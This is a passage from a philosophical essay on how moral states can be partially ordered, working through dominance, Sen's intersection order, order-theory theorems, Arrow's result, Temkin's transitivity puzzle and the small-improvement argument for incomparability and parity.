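The problem is less serious for an order of moral states. When we choose "morally better" as the covering consideration, we take the moral point of view, from which charity is better than the hobby. The problem remains for someone who asks what to do all things considered, because a moral order doesn't determine how much morality should weigh against their own interests. It could also return within the moral order if it is morally permissible for people to favour themselves to some extent. We would then need to decide whether a society that demands great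 sacrifices for the common good is better than one that demands less.

### Deeper concepts and wider inclusion

Michele Moody-Adams applies "better" to people's understanding. In "The Idea of Moral Progress" (1999), she argues that moral progress in belief consists in grasping more deeply the moral concepts we already have, and that progress in practice consists in putting that deeper understanding into effect. Her main example, as Buchanan and Powell describe it, is the discovery that equality applies between men and women, not just among men. The people who made this discovery examined and removed an arbitrary limit on a concept they already had.

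This standard can rank two understandings of the same concept when one keeps what was right in the other and corrects a restriction. It doesn't rank two societies when one understands equality better and the other understands mercy better. It also has difficulty comparing societies that lack a common concept. Buchanan and Powell think it covers too little. The concept of sexual harassment, for example, was new and let victims name a wrong for which they had no words. Moody-Adams could reply that it deepened an older concept, such as respect. But Buchanan and Powell point out that she gives no criterion for telling a new concept from a better understanding of an old one, so we can't tell whether this reply would succeed.

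They propose ten types of progress instead. These include following valid norms more closely, better moral concepts, better reasoning and better motivation. People can also come to see that something they condemned is harmless, such as lending money at interest, or that something they accepted is wrong, such as duelling. One type of progress can occur without another. In the case of factory farming, for example, understanding has improved but motivation hasn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, but most still buy its products.

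The list shows where to look for improvement, but using it often requires already knowing what counts as better. Lifting a prohibition is progress only if the prohibition was unjustified. For Buchanan and Powell, a better state conforms better to valid norms or realises sound values more fully, so using the list requires some view of which norms are valid. They are wary of fixing the content of that view because people make mistakes about morality. In practice, we therefore rank the pairs we are confident about and leave others open.

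One type of moral improvement, wider moral inclusion, has a simple mathematical form. Each moral code is represented by the set of beings whose interests it counts, and one code is at least as inclusive as another if its set contains the other's. A code that counts men and women is more inclusive than a code that counts only men, and so is a code that counts men and animals. But neither of these two wider sets contains the other, so the two codes are incomparable in inclusiveness.

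But a more inclusive moral code isn't always better. Buchanan and Powell give the example of treating sacred objects as if they had interests, which can harm beings that really have them. We can correct for this by comparing mistakes. A code makes a mistake when it leaves out a being that should count or includes one that shouldn't. One code is better than another if it avoids at least one of the other's mistakes and makes no new ones.

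| Code | Who counts | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| P | Men | Omits women and animals |
| Q | Men and women | Omits animals |
| R | Men and animals | Omits women |
| S | Men and sacred objects | Omits women and animals, includes sacred objects |

S is better than P if we judge by inclusion alone, but worse if we judge by mistakes. Q and R are both better than P but unranked against each other. In the table we assume that men, women and animals should count and sacred objects shouldn't, so the ideal code is the one with no mistakes. But we don't need to know the whole ideal to compare two codes. We can rank Q above P knowing only that women should count, since the two codes agree about everything else.

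### Solving problems

Kitcher views moral progress as problem-solving because he thinks morality began as a way of making up for the limits of human altruism. Amanda Roth also defends a problem-solving view in "Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving" (2012). Both views can rank a practice against its replacement in the same society, but they may be unable to rank some practices from societies that faced different problems.

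Kitcher's criteria can also conflict. Lumer lists three: making up for failures of altruism, easing social tension, and helping a group succeed in competition with others. A peaceful, prosperous and egalitarian society might do very well on the first two but lose a war to a stronger neighbour. Lumer objects that Kitcher doesn't justify the criteria and that they are too vague for comparing reforms. The vagueness is a difficulty, but conflict between the criteria would by itself only leave the two societies unranked.

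Kitcher later proposed a procedure, which he calls democratic contractualism, for deciding what counts as a solution. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines this procedure. Everyone a practice might affect joins a conversation in which they know the relevant facts, regard one another as equals and have sympathy for one another. They first agree that something is an urgent problem and then look for a response that all of them would endorse. A change is progress if it would survive in an indefinitely long series of such justified decisions.

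Kitcher's newer test deals with the case of the country that weakens an oppressive state, then strengthens it again and ends up where it began. Under this test, weakening the state wasn't progress, because people didn't retain the change. But the test may exclude too much. If a country first lets women vote in local elections and later in all elections, the original rule doesn't survive either, although it was surely an improvement. Kitcher could say that women's right to vote in local elections survives, but he would then have to specify which part of a reform must last. The test is also hard to apply because it depends on an endless series of future decisions.

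*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* compares the procedure with John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is just solely because people followed the right procedure. If progress works the same way, we have no independent standard for checking the outcome. Kitcher himself raises the case of false consciousness, in which oppressed people accept the norms that hold them back. If women in a patriarchal society don't complain, nobody puts their situation on the agenda. The procedure then gives no reason to rank a more equal society above theirs.

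Kitcher's remedy is for societies to review such restrictions from time to time even if nobody objects to them. This seems sensible, but it is hard to explain why we need the review unless we already suspect the restrictions are bad. The procedure works better for finding out which practices harm people than for defining what makes one practice better than another.

### Moral facts and corrected errors

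Moral realists believe that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they can say that one moral outlook is better than another when it fits those truths more closely. Peter Singer thinks reasoning leads us towards one such truth, that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Michael Huemer points to the sharp decline of torture, slavery and colonial conquest over recent centuries. He thinks the best explanation of this shift towards liberal values is that those values are true.

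We can turn "closer to the truth" into an order by listing moral questions and comparing mistakes, as with the four codes. Outlook A is better than outlook B if A gets right every question that B gets right, and at least one more. If each is right about something that the other gets wrong, they are incomparable. So even if every moral question had a correct answer, this order could be incomplete.

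Comparing moral outlooks on a fixed list of questions requires someone to choose the questions, but it avoids a problem with Karl Popper's attempt to compare whole theories by the true and false statements that follow from them. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory. Every moral outlook so far has probably contained some mistake, so his definition would rank almost none of them against each other.

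In "Explanation and Practical Reason" (1993), Charles Taylor argues that we can show one view to be better than another by examining the move between them. This doesn't require us to know the moral facts. In his example, Joe resents Anne and is unsure whether he loves her, because he has assumed, without thinking clearly about it, that love and resentment are incompatible. When he realises that they aren't, he becomes certain that he loves her. He can trust his new view over his old one because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Taylor also counts a move as an improvement if it removes a contradiction or takes account of something relevant that people had ignored.

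A society can correct itself in the same way. If people believe that cruelty is wrong only when the victim can feel pain, and they begin to care about fish after learning that fish feel pain, they are taking account of a fact they had missed. We don't need a complete theory of animal ethics to see that this is an improvement.

Taylor's standard ranks pairs of views that such a move connects. It doesn't rank two traditions that have each corrected different errors in a common ancestor if neither can show the other a mistake. The ranking also may not be transitive if every correction counts as an improvement. A society might correct one error while falling back into an older one, and a series of such moves could lead back to where it started. We can prevent this by counting a move as an improvement only if it removes an error and introduces no new one. The set of errors then shrinks at every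 step, so no series of improvements can return to its starting point. This stricter condition will leave more pairs unranked, because many real changes bring new mistakes.

### Does the present always win?

All these standards come from people alive now or in the recent past, so it may seem that any order we build will rank the present highest. Sauer describes this worry as a suspicion that judgments of progress are self-congratulatory. The present might rank lower if we judged it by the values of an earlier age.

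Whether the objection works depends on what we rank. Suppose we rank moral codes by how many of their answers agree with today's. Today's code agrees with itself on everything, so it comes first whatever it contains. People in 1800 could have used the same method to put their own code first. This ranking measures how similar other codes are to ours but gives us no reason to think ours is better.

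If we rank states of the world, the comparison is no longer circular. Using our own values doesn't guarantee a flattering result, because a society can hold a value and fail to live by it. If we think that the suffering of animals matters, a country with millions of animals in factory farms ranks below the same country before it had factory farms, at least in that respect. Jamieson's list of improvements includes the abolition of war and respect for nature, and no present society has achieved either.

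The objection still applies to moral beliefs. One reply, from Sauer, is that we also judge earlier science by our present standards, since we have no others, so using them isn't always a mistake. But scientists can test a theory against observations that don't depend on its being the current theory, and it is less clear what plays this role in morality.

His other reply is that present values developed out of earlier ones. In his story, some chess players were unhappy with the rules, and the group gradually turned chess into poker by adopting new rules because they worked better for more people. This history matters, but gradual development isn't enough to show improvement, since a society can also come to accept surveillance or cruelty in small steps. We also need to know whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

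Lumer makes a similar point about what he calls the fallacy from evolution, the inference that a morality is better because it came later. He avoids circularity by justifying the standard before applying it to history. He starts from ordinary practical interests and asks what kind of moral standard would serve everyone, for example by helping to settle conflicts. He then defines what is morally desirable and judges the past by it. His starting point is still open to question, because a standard that has to serve the interests of those who adopt it may do less for animals, who can't adopt one. Lumer also admits that every coherent theory of progress will come out well when judged by its own standard. He thinks the remedy is to compare how well people can justify the competing theories.

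The most useful test is whether earlier people could have accepted the standard. Taylor's corrections pass this test when they start from something those people already believed. Someone who believed that equals deserve equal treatment, but thought women less capable than men, could have recognised evidence of women's abilities as relevant. The test should include the people at the bottom of a society as well as its rulers, since enslaved people didn't need twenty-first-century values to object to slavery.

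The test won't cover every comparison. Thomas Nagel distinguishes moral truths that people could always have discovered, such as the wrongness of slavery, from those that became accessible only through historical experience. He thinks, for example, that people living under feudalism couldn't have grasped the reasons for freedom of expression, because they lacked the modern idea of the individual's relation to the state. If Nagel is right, we can't defend some comparisons with the past in terms that people of the time would have understood. We can still make those comparisons, but the charge of circularity is stronger against them, and it would be reasonable to be less confident in them.

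### Does the order need moral realism?

The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that because moral realism is false, the expression "moral progress" has no useful meaning. Other philosophers argue in the opposite direction, that abolition was obviously progress, so any theory that implies otherwise must be false. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks both sides oversimplify, because realists and their opponents can each make sense of progress in their own terms.

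The definition of a preorder doesn't specify what makes the relation hold. A realist can read x ≻ y as a fact about x and y. A constructivist such as Lumer can read it as saying that x is better than y by a standard that people have good reason to adopt. A relativist can read it as true relative to a culture's values, which gives a separate order for each set of values. The relativist can then speak of progress within each order but can't single out one order as correct.

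Albersmeier notes that antirealists usually accept that apparent moral progress is a challenge for them and try to explain it in other ways. Sauer offers one such explanation in response to the claim that societies have converged on shared values and that only moral facts could explain the convergence. He argues that cultures shared their basic values from the start, so there was no great disagreement to overcome. Huemer and Sauer therefore disagree about whether history gives evidence of moral facts, but they could still agree that abolition was an improvement and use the same order to rank it.

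Moral realism affects how we understand the gaps in the ordering. If there are moral facts, two states that we can't rank may still have a correct ranking that we haven't discovered. If "better" means only what the participants in Kitcher's ideal conversation would endorse, and they would never agree about two practices, there is no further fact about which is better. An antirealist can still attribute some gaps to ignorance, since we may not know what the participants would conclude.

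## Constructing the order from several standards

After choosing what to compare and by which standards, we have to combine the standards into one order. The most cautious way is dominance. One state dominates another if it is at least as good on every standard and better on at least one. The earlier comparisons of freedom and solidarity, of claims to the flute, and of societies under Macklin's two principles all used this rule.

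Dominance doesn't require us to decide how much each standard matters, but it ranks very few pairs when there are many standards.

### How often one state dominates another

Suppose two states, A and B, get random scores on d standards, with no ties and with scores on different standards independent of each other. A then has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher than B on any one standard and a (1/2)^d chance of scoring higher on all of them. B has the same chance of scoring higher than A on all of them, so the chance that one state dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d).

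| Number of standards | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one state dominates | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/512 |

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for people who have to optimise several things at once, such as the cost and quality of a car. In its tests on artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each, fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. An undominated solution is a maximal one, so calling an option maximal means very little when there are twenty standards.

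Real societies don't get their scores at random. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more common when the objectives tend to rise together and less common when one tends to fall as another rises. One society will therefore dominate another more often than the formula suggests if Jeremy Evans is right that welfare usually rises with cooperation, autonomy and political participation, and less often if gains in freedom usually reduce solidarity.

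A single reform also leaves many standards unaffected. If it affects only three of ten, we can ignore the other seven, and the chance that either the state before the reform or the state after it dominates the other is 1/4 instead of 1/512. Dominance is therefore more useful for judging a particular reform than for comparing two centuries.

The number of standards depends partly on how we describe them. We can count freedom as one standard or divide it into freedom of speech, movement and worship. Dividing it makes dominance rarer, but counting it as one standard requires us to decide how much each freedom matters. If we treat each person's interests as a separate standard, even abolition does not count as an improvement, because slaveholders lost by it.

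Dominance also leaves some easy comparisons unresolved. A state that is far better on nine standards and very slightly worse on the tenth doesn't dominate the other state. An AI system that relied on dominance alone would therefore fail to distinguish this easy choice from a hard one.

### The intersection order

Sen's method starts with several complete rankings and keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. The result is called the intersection order. The rankings may belong to different people, but Sen points out that they can also come from different kinds of reasoning that one person takes seriously.

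In many applications, the rankings come from giving different weights to the same standards. Suppose N is a country's current state, and X, Y and Z are the states that three possible reforms would produce. We score each state for freedom and solidarity, give freedom a weight w between 0 and 1 and solidarity a weight 1 − w, and add the weighted scores.

| State | Freedom | Solidarity | Weighted total |
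|---|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 4 | 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 |
| X | 7 | 5 | 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w |
| Z | 9 | 1 | 9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w |

X and Y both dominate N, so they have higher totals than N at every weight. The verdict on each of the other four pairs depends on w. X and Y have the same total when 5 + 2w = 8 − 3w, which gives w = 0.6. Below that weight Y is better, and above it X is better. We can find the other switching points the same way.

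| Pair | Switching point | Better below it | Better above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z and N | 0.375 | N | Z |
| X and Y | 0.6 | Y | X |
| Y and Z | 7/11, about 0.636 | Y | Z |
| X and Z | 2/3, about 0.667 | X | Z |

The intersection order ranks a pair if its switching point lies outside the range of weights we allow. As we narrow the range, more switching points fall outside it, so the order ranks more pairs.

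| Weights admitted | Pairs ranked | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 of 6 | X and Y are better than N |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 of 6 | Z is also better than N |
| 0.4 to 0.65 | 4 of 6 | X is also better than Z |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 6 of 6 | Y is better than X, X than Z, and Z than N |

We can check a verdict by calculating the totals at the two ends of the range. The totals change at a steady rate as w rises, so a state that leads at both ends also leads everywhere in between. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, Z ranks above N because Z scores 4.2 at 0.4 and 6.6 at 0.7, while N scores 4 at both. But X trails Y at 0.4 (5.8 against 6.8) and leads at 0.7 (6.4 against 5.9), so X and Y are incomparable.

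If we admit every weight from 0 to 1, we get the dominance order again, and if we admit only one, we get a complete ranking. If we admit some weights but not all, people can agree that all three reforms would improve the country without agreeing on which is best.

Narrowing the range of weights can add verdicts but never reverses one, so we can keep what we have established while we argue about the weights. Widening the range can remove verdicts. Suppose everyone gives freedom a weight between 0.4 and 0.7, and then someone joins who gives it 0.3. On that person's ranking, Z scores 3.4 and N scores 4, so Z and N become unranked, because a verdict requires every ranking we admit to agree.

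### Justifying a narrower range

One reason to exclude a weight is that hardly anyone can accept its consequences. A weight of 1 on freedom implies that the smallest gain in freedom is worth any loss of solidarity. Sen similarly objects that Rawls's priority for the worst-off can put a tiny gain for that group above huge losses for others who are also very badly off. This kind of argument works against extreme weights, but it doesn't settle whether the limit should be 0.4 or 0.3.

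We can also work backwards from a case to the weights. Anyone who is sure that Z would be better than N must give freedom a weight above 0.375. Several such judgments together may limit the weights to a fairly narrow range. But we can't then count the ranking of Z above N in the order's favour, because we chose the weights to get that result.

Discussion may narrow the range further. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen expects public reasoning to settle some differences through arguments about both facts and values. Boot is more doubtful, since he thinks people who rank principles differently usually do so for reasons that survive discussion, not because they lack information. He quotes Rawls's warning that if we can't explain the weights by reasonable ethical criteria, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". Boot concludes that Sen's method reflects disagreement but doesn't resolve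 it.

Boot is right about that, but the method is still useful if people agree on enough pairs. A review of Sen's book in La Vie des idées, a French online journal, questions why diverse people should agree even about ridding the world of famine if they have no reason to converge on Rawls's principles. The example partly answers this, since people whose weights range from 0.4 to 0.7 disagree about every pair of reforms but all prefer each reform to the present. Agreeing on one pair takes much less than agreeing on principles. We can only find out whether people do agree about a given pair by asking them.

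We also have to decide whose rankings to admit. Sen gives two reasons for counting a person's judgment: the decision affects them, or their view offers insight that others lack. The second reason can apply to people in distant countries, who may notice a local prejudice. Neither reason allows us to leave someone out because their ranking creates a gap. Otherwise, we could make any order complete by ignoring enough people.

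Economists are still developing this approach. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study incomplete rankings for cases such as pandemic policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. Such disagreement can leave some states unranked. In the earlier example of two people's well-being, levels of 25 and 1 ranked above 16 and 9 on the plain total but below them on the sum of square roots, so neither state ranks above the other if we admit both methods. Levels of 20 and 10, however, rank above 25 and 1 by both methods (30 against 26, and about 7.6 against 6). Dominance could not rank that pair, because one person is worse off with 20 and 10.

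### What the scores assume

To establish dominance, we only need to know which state does better on each standard. Weighted totals also require the differences between scores to be meaningful. If we know only how the four states rank on solidarity, we could replace each solidarity score with its square, since this preserves their order. N becomes (4, 16) and Z becomes (9, 1). With equal weights, N's total rises from 4 to 10, while Z's stays at 5. This change reverses the ranking of Z and N for all weights from 0.4 to 0.55, but X and Y still dominate N.

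The weights also depend on the units. With the original scores and a weight of 0.5 on freedom, gaining one point of freedom makes up for losing one point of solidarity. If we double all the solidarity scores, we need a weight of 2/3 on freedom to keep the same trade-off. A range such as 0.4 to 0.7 therefore means nothing until we define a point of freedom and a point of solidarity.

A weighted total also assumes that the rate of trade-off between standards never changes, so losing a point of solidarity counts the same whether a society has plenty or almost none left. Someone who rejects this can allow other formulas, including ones that penalise very low scores, but each new formula may make more cases incomparable.

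These are demanding assumptions. Sen (1976) thinks people are much more likely to agree on who is better off than on numbers for how well off each person is. The same is probably true of freedom and solidarity. Verdicts that rest on dominance are therefore more secure than those that rest on weights, so the basis for each verdict is worth recording.

### Two theorems about completeness

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has a complete extension, meaning a ranking of all the items that keeps every comparison in the original order. The proof adds the missing comparisons one at a time. If neither a nor b ranks above the other, we can rank a above b and add any other comparisons that transitivity then requires. This can't cause a contradiction, because a contradiction would mean that b already ranked above a. We repeat the step until no comparisons are missing. If there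 are infinitely many items, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a complete ranking exists but gives no method for finding one.

When we admit all weights in the example, we know only that X and Y are better than N. Eight complete rankings are compatible with this, since X and Y can come in either order and Z can go in any of four places. Only five of the eight correspond to some weight. No weight gives the ranking Z, Y, X, N, for example, because Z beats Y only if w is above 0.636 and Y beats X only if w is below 0.6. So a complete ranking may respect every agreed comparison and still not match any weighting of the original standards.

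Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, proved a second theorem, that every partial order is the intersection of its complete extensions. For any unranked pair, one extension ranks the first item higher and another ranks the second higher. Keeping only the comparisons that all the extensions share therefore leaves those pairs unranked and preserves every original comparison. Often a few extensions are enough. The example needs only two, the ranking by freedom alone (Z, X, Y, N) and the ranking by solidarity alone (Y, X, N, Z). Dushnik and Miller call the smallest number needed the dimension of the order, and they show that orders of every dimension exist.

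Both theorems also hold for preorders. Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, proves this by applying the original theorems to the classes of tied items.

Szpilrajn's theorem implies that consistent gaps in a moral order can't refute the view that the order is really complete and we see only part of it. But the theorem isn't evidence for that view either, since an incomplete order usually has many complete extensions and the theorem doesn't identify any of them as the right one. The number of extensions grows very quickly with the number of items. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) reports an estimate for orders formed by intersecting random rankings, the model behind the 2^(1−d) formula. Two rankings of n items give roughly (c√n)^n complete extensions, where c is a constant.

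An extension also only has to keep the comparisons in the original order, not the principles that led to them, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier result about infinite populations, where no complete ranking satisfied two modest principles. The incomplete rankings that satisfy both principles have complete extensions, but every such extension violates one of the principles.

Dushnik and Miller's theorem applies to any partial order, including one made up at random. It shows that we can describe a person's incomplete ranking as if a panel of judges had produced it, each with a complete ranking. It doesn't show that the person has such a panel in mind, or that any of the judges' rankings would be reasonable. So the theorem doesn't establish that every gap in the person's ranking is a disagreement between complete points of view.

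Logic doesn't require completeness either. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen observes that we can still answer every question we ask about an incomplete order: if x and y are incomparable, then neither is at least as good as the other. He calls a gap tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if the gap is itself the conclusion. The theorems hold for both kinds, so we can't use them to determine which kind we have. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that we can always extend an incomplete order to meet a definition that requires completeness, such as the one in the AI safety text *Order-theoretic optimization*, but only by adding rankings that our values may not support.

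### Majority rule among standards

We might try to fill the gaps by majority rule, counting one state as better than another if it does better on most of the standards. Here is what can happen with three standards.

| State | Freedom | Solidarity | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 3 |

F beats G on freedom and security, G beats H on freedom and solidarity, and H beats F on solidarity and security. The relation therefore forms a cycle, so it isn't transitive and can't be a preorder. Boot's three parties produced the same cycle when they voted on need, utility and liberty, and surveys of moral judgments can produce one too. But a single person who accepts all three standards and counts them equally will also get this cycle, so it doesn't require disagreement between people.

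Such cycles are not very common with so few standards. Each standard can rank three states in six ways, so three standards give 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. But a rule for moral improvement should never produce one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule ranks each pair of states using only how the standards rank that pair, and follows the standards whenever they all agree. If there are at least three states, the rule can't always produce a complete and transitive ranking unless a single standard decides everything. Sen takes results like this as a reason to ask which of the conditions to give up.

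If we give up completeness, dominance meets Arrow's other conditions. But we can't do much better than dominance while using only rankings. Under those conditions, there is always some group of standards that settles a pair when its members agree and leaves it unranked when any two of them strictly disagree. If every standard belongs to that group, any conflict between standards leaves the pair unranked. To rank more pairs, we need to know how much better one state is on each standard, so we are back to scores and weights. Weighted totals can't produce a cycle, because each state gets a single number. With equal weights, F, G and H each score 6 and are tied.

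### Is "better" transitive?

In *Rethinking the Good*, Larry Temkin (2014) challenges an assumption behind all these constructions. He has asked thousands of people to compare two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the victim later forgets completely. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that well over 95% of people think the life without torture is better, however long the two lives last.

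He also asks whether it is better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain, without asking how bad the pain is.

These two answers conflict. If we start with the two years of torture and make the pain a tenth milder and twice as long at each step, then after 44 steps the pain is less than 1% as intense as at the start. We can suppose that this is about as bad as an occasional extra mosquito bite. By the second answer, each life in the series is better than the next. If "better" is transitive, the life with torture is then better than the life with extra bites, which nearly everyone denies.

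Temkin used to conclude that "better, all things considered" isn't transitive, but he now thinks this was too strong. He argues instead that three claims can't all be true: "better" is transitive, a slightly worse pain is preferable to a much longer one, and no amount of trivial discomfort is as bad as torture. Each seems hard to give up, and he doesn't say which one to reject.

Temkin explains the conflict by saying that we use different criteria for different pairs. We more or less multiply intensity by duration when two pains are similar, but not when one is torture and the other is an itch. According to Voorhoeve's *Vaulting Intuition* (2013), Temkin holds that how good something is can depend on what we compare it with. If so, A could be better than B and B better than C, each by the factors relevant to that pair, without A being better than C. Temkin still accepts that if A is better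 than B, B isn't better than A in the same context. But we could no longer choose a car by comparing two at a time and discarding the worse one, because a car we had discarded might be better than the one we ended up with.

The philosopher John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. Temkin grants that people can use the words that way, but he is asking what we have most reason to prefer, and he thinks a definition can't settle that. Temkin seems right that Broome's reply doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if "better than" is transitive by definition, we still have to withdraw one of our judgments about pain, and we can't work out which one from the definition.

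Total utilitarians would withdraw the judgment about torture. In the series above, intensity times duration goes up by 80% at every step, so they think the last life really is the worst. They can add that our intuitions are unreliable here because the last pain lasts about 35 trillion years, which nobody can imagine. Temkin answers that we can build similar cases by spreading small pains over many people at one time. He also thinks few of us would let an innocent person suffer for years to give any number of people one lick of a lollipop each. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) accepts that our beliefs conflict, but concludes that most of Temkin's examples aren't a good enough reason to deny transitivity. The exception is a case involving infinity, which it treats as particularly troubling.

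A partial order allows another reply, that some neighbouring lives in the series are unranked. One unranked pair isn't enough. Take four lives, from A (torture) through B and C to D (extra bites). People judge that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. If we withdraw only the judgment about B and C, the other three imply by transitivity that C is better than B, so the pair is still ranked, but in reverse. If we also withdraw the judgment about C and D, then D is better than A and A is better than B, but C can be unranked against all three. So we can keep both transitivity and the judgment about torture if at least two pairs of neighbours are unranked. We then have to say that, in a few places along the series, a shorter pain is neither better nor worse than a slightly milder one that lasts twice as long. That is hard to accept, but it seems easier to accept than the claim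 that torture is better than mosquito bites.

The intersection order is transitive whatever we think of Temkin's example. If every admitted ranking puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then every one of them puts x at least as high as z. But this doesn't answer his challenge. Suppose we admit one ranking by total pain and another by the worst pain in each life. These rankings order every pair in the series in opposite ways, because each later life has more pain in total and a milder worst pain. There is no cycle, but torture and one extra mosquito bite a month are now unranked, although nearly everyone can rank them.

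The problem can also arise in judging social change, since many changes happen in small steps. Suppose each of forty reforms gives up a little privacy for what seems a larger gain in security. Someone who approves of each reform may still find the final state, with constant surveillance, worse than the first. To keep the order transitive, that person must withdraw at least one of these judgments. They will notice the conflict only if they compare the last state directly with the first, as well as each state with the one before it.

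## What it means when neither state is better

People who give freedom a weight between 0.4 and 0.7 agree that reforms X and Y would both improve the country, but disagree about which is better. The intersection order therefore leaves X and Y unranked, without explaining why. There is a well-known argument against inferring from the missing ranking that the two states are equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

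In an example that Ruth Chang adapted from Joseph Raz, someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer and judges that neither is better. If the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars, the musical career is better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the legal one. If the original careers had been equally good, the extra ten dollars would have made the musical career better than the legal one. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl trace this argument to Ronald de Sousa's work in 1974 and credit Raz with making it influential (*The case for comparability*, 2022).

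In general terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

Suppose, for contradiction, that A and B were equally good. A+ is at least as good as A, which is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ is at least as good as B. By the third step A+ is not better than B, so B must also be at least as good as A+. But A is at least as good as B, so A is at least as good as A+, which contradicts the second step. Since A and B are not equally good and neither is better, they form a gap.

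Rønnow-Rasmussen applies the argument to moral progress. Eve has lost her prejudices, while Charlie has become very compassionate, and neither seems to have made more progress than the other. If Eve had become slightly less prejudiced, it could be reasonable to deny that she had overtaken Charlie. In that case, the two had not made equal progress before that change.

The same argument applies to whole societies. Suppose a government moves a people out of the Amazon rain forest to drill for oil, and we judge the country neither better nor worse afterwards. One per cent more oil would make the outcome slightly better, but it would hardly settle whether the relocation was an improvement. So the states before and after were not equally good, because if they had been, any gain would have made the later one better.

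The third step is hard to establish, because we may be entitled to say only that A+ is not *clearly* better than B. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects for this reason that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague words. If A+ might be better than B, then A and B might be equally good. The argument therefore depends on why we are reluctant to rank A and B.

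### Incomparability

Raz's own explanation was that no value relation holds between the two options. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, quote his 1986 test, which treats the pattern in the argument as the sign of "incommensurability". Raz used that word interchangeably with "incomparability", but many later writers separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things can be incommensurable but still comparable, because we can know that one is better without being able to measure how much better it is.

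The main reason to believe in incomparability is that different standards are hard to weigh against each other. Dorr and colleagues quote a 1975 example from Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. We have no rule for weighing these two signs of cleverness. If nothing about cleverness favours one way of weighing them over another, it seems arbitrary to insist that one man must be cleverer or that they are exactly equal. The same reasoning applies to weighing freedom against solidarity.

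But the lack of a single correct weighting doesn't imply that neither state is better. On every weighting from 0.4 to 0.7, X is better than Y, worse than Y or equal to it. If we have no reason to choose among the weightings, it may be indeterminate which state is better, which is different from its being false that either state is better.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises another of Chang's objections. People facing a hard choice sometimes reasonably conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, which would be difficult to explain if the options could not be compared at all. Raz's defenders can answer that these people appeal to something besides the values of the two options, such as an earlier commitment. So the objection is weaker for an order of moral states, because that order is about which state is better, not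 which one somebody could reasonably choose.

### Parity

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable. She accepts the small-improvement argument, but thinks two items can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity, when neither is better and they are not equal.

*Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) sets out Chang's case for parity, which compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems to be the better artist, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally good. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a much worse artist of Michelangelo's kind. Mozart is clearly better than this artist, so the two are comparable. She then improves the weak artist in small steps, each in only one respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that a small improvement in one respect can't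 make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with the artist at the end of the chain, and therefore with Michelangelo.

This resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing a single grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing all of them does. Rabinowicz points out that "comparable" may be vague in the same way. The weak artist could be clearly comparable with Mozart while Michelangelo is clearly not, with borderline cases between them. We would then be wrong to accept every step in the chain, even if we couldn't say where it failed.

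Chang also restricts her argument to comparisons we make by informal balancing, because a fixed rule such as dominance can produce a sudden break. Suppose one state has five points each of freedom and solidarity, and another has three points of solidarity and a rising level of freedom. Under dominance, the second state is worse until its freedom exceeds five points, when the two become incomparable.

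| Freedom and solidarity of the second state | Compared with a state at 5 and 5 |
|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | Worse |
| 5 and 3 | Worse |
| 6 and 3 | Unranked |
| 7 and 3 | Unranked |

In a dominance order, one extra point of freedom is enough to make a state incomparable with one that has more solidarity. The chaining argument therefore gives us no reason to call these incomparable cases parity. It could still apply when people weigh freedom against solidarity by judgment, as long as vagueness doesn't explain why they find the comparison difficult.

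### Vagueness

Some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but in borderline cases it is indeterminate whether someone is bald. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way, and that philosophers have mistaken its borderline cases for incomparability.

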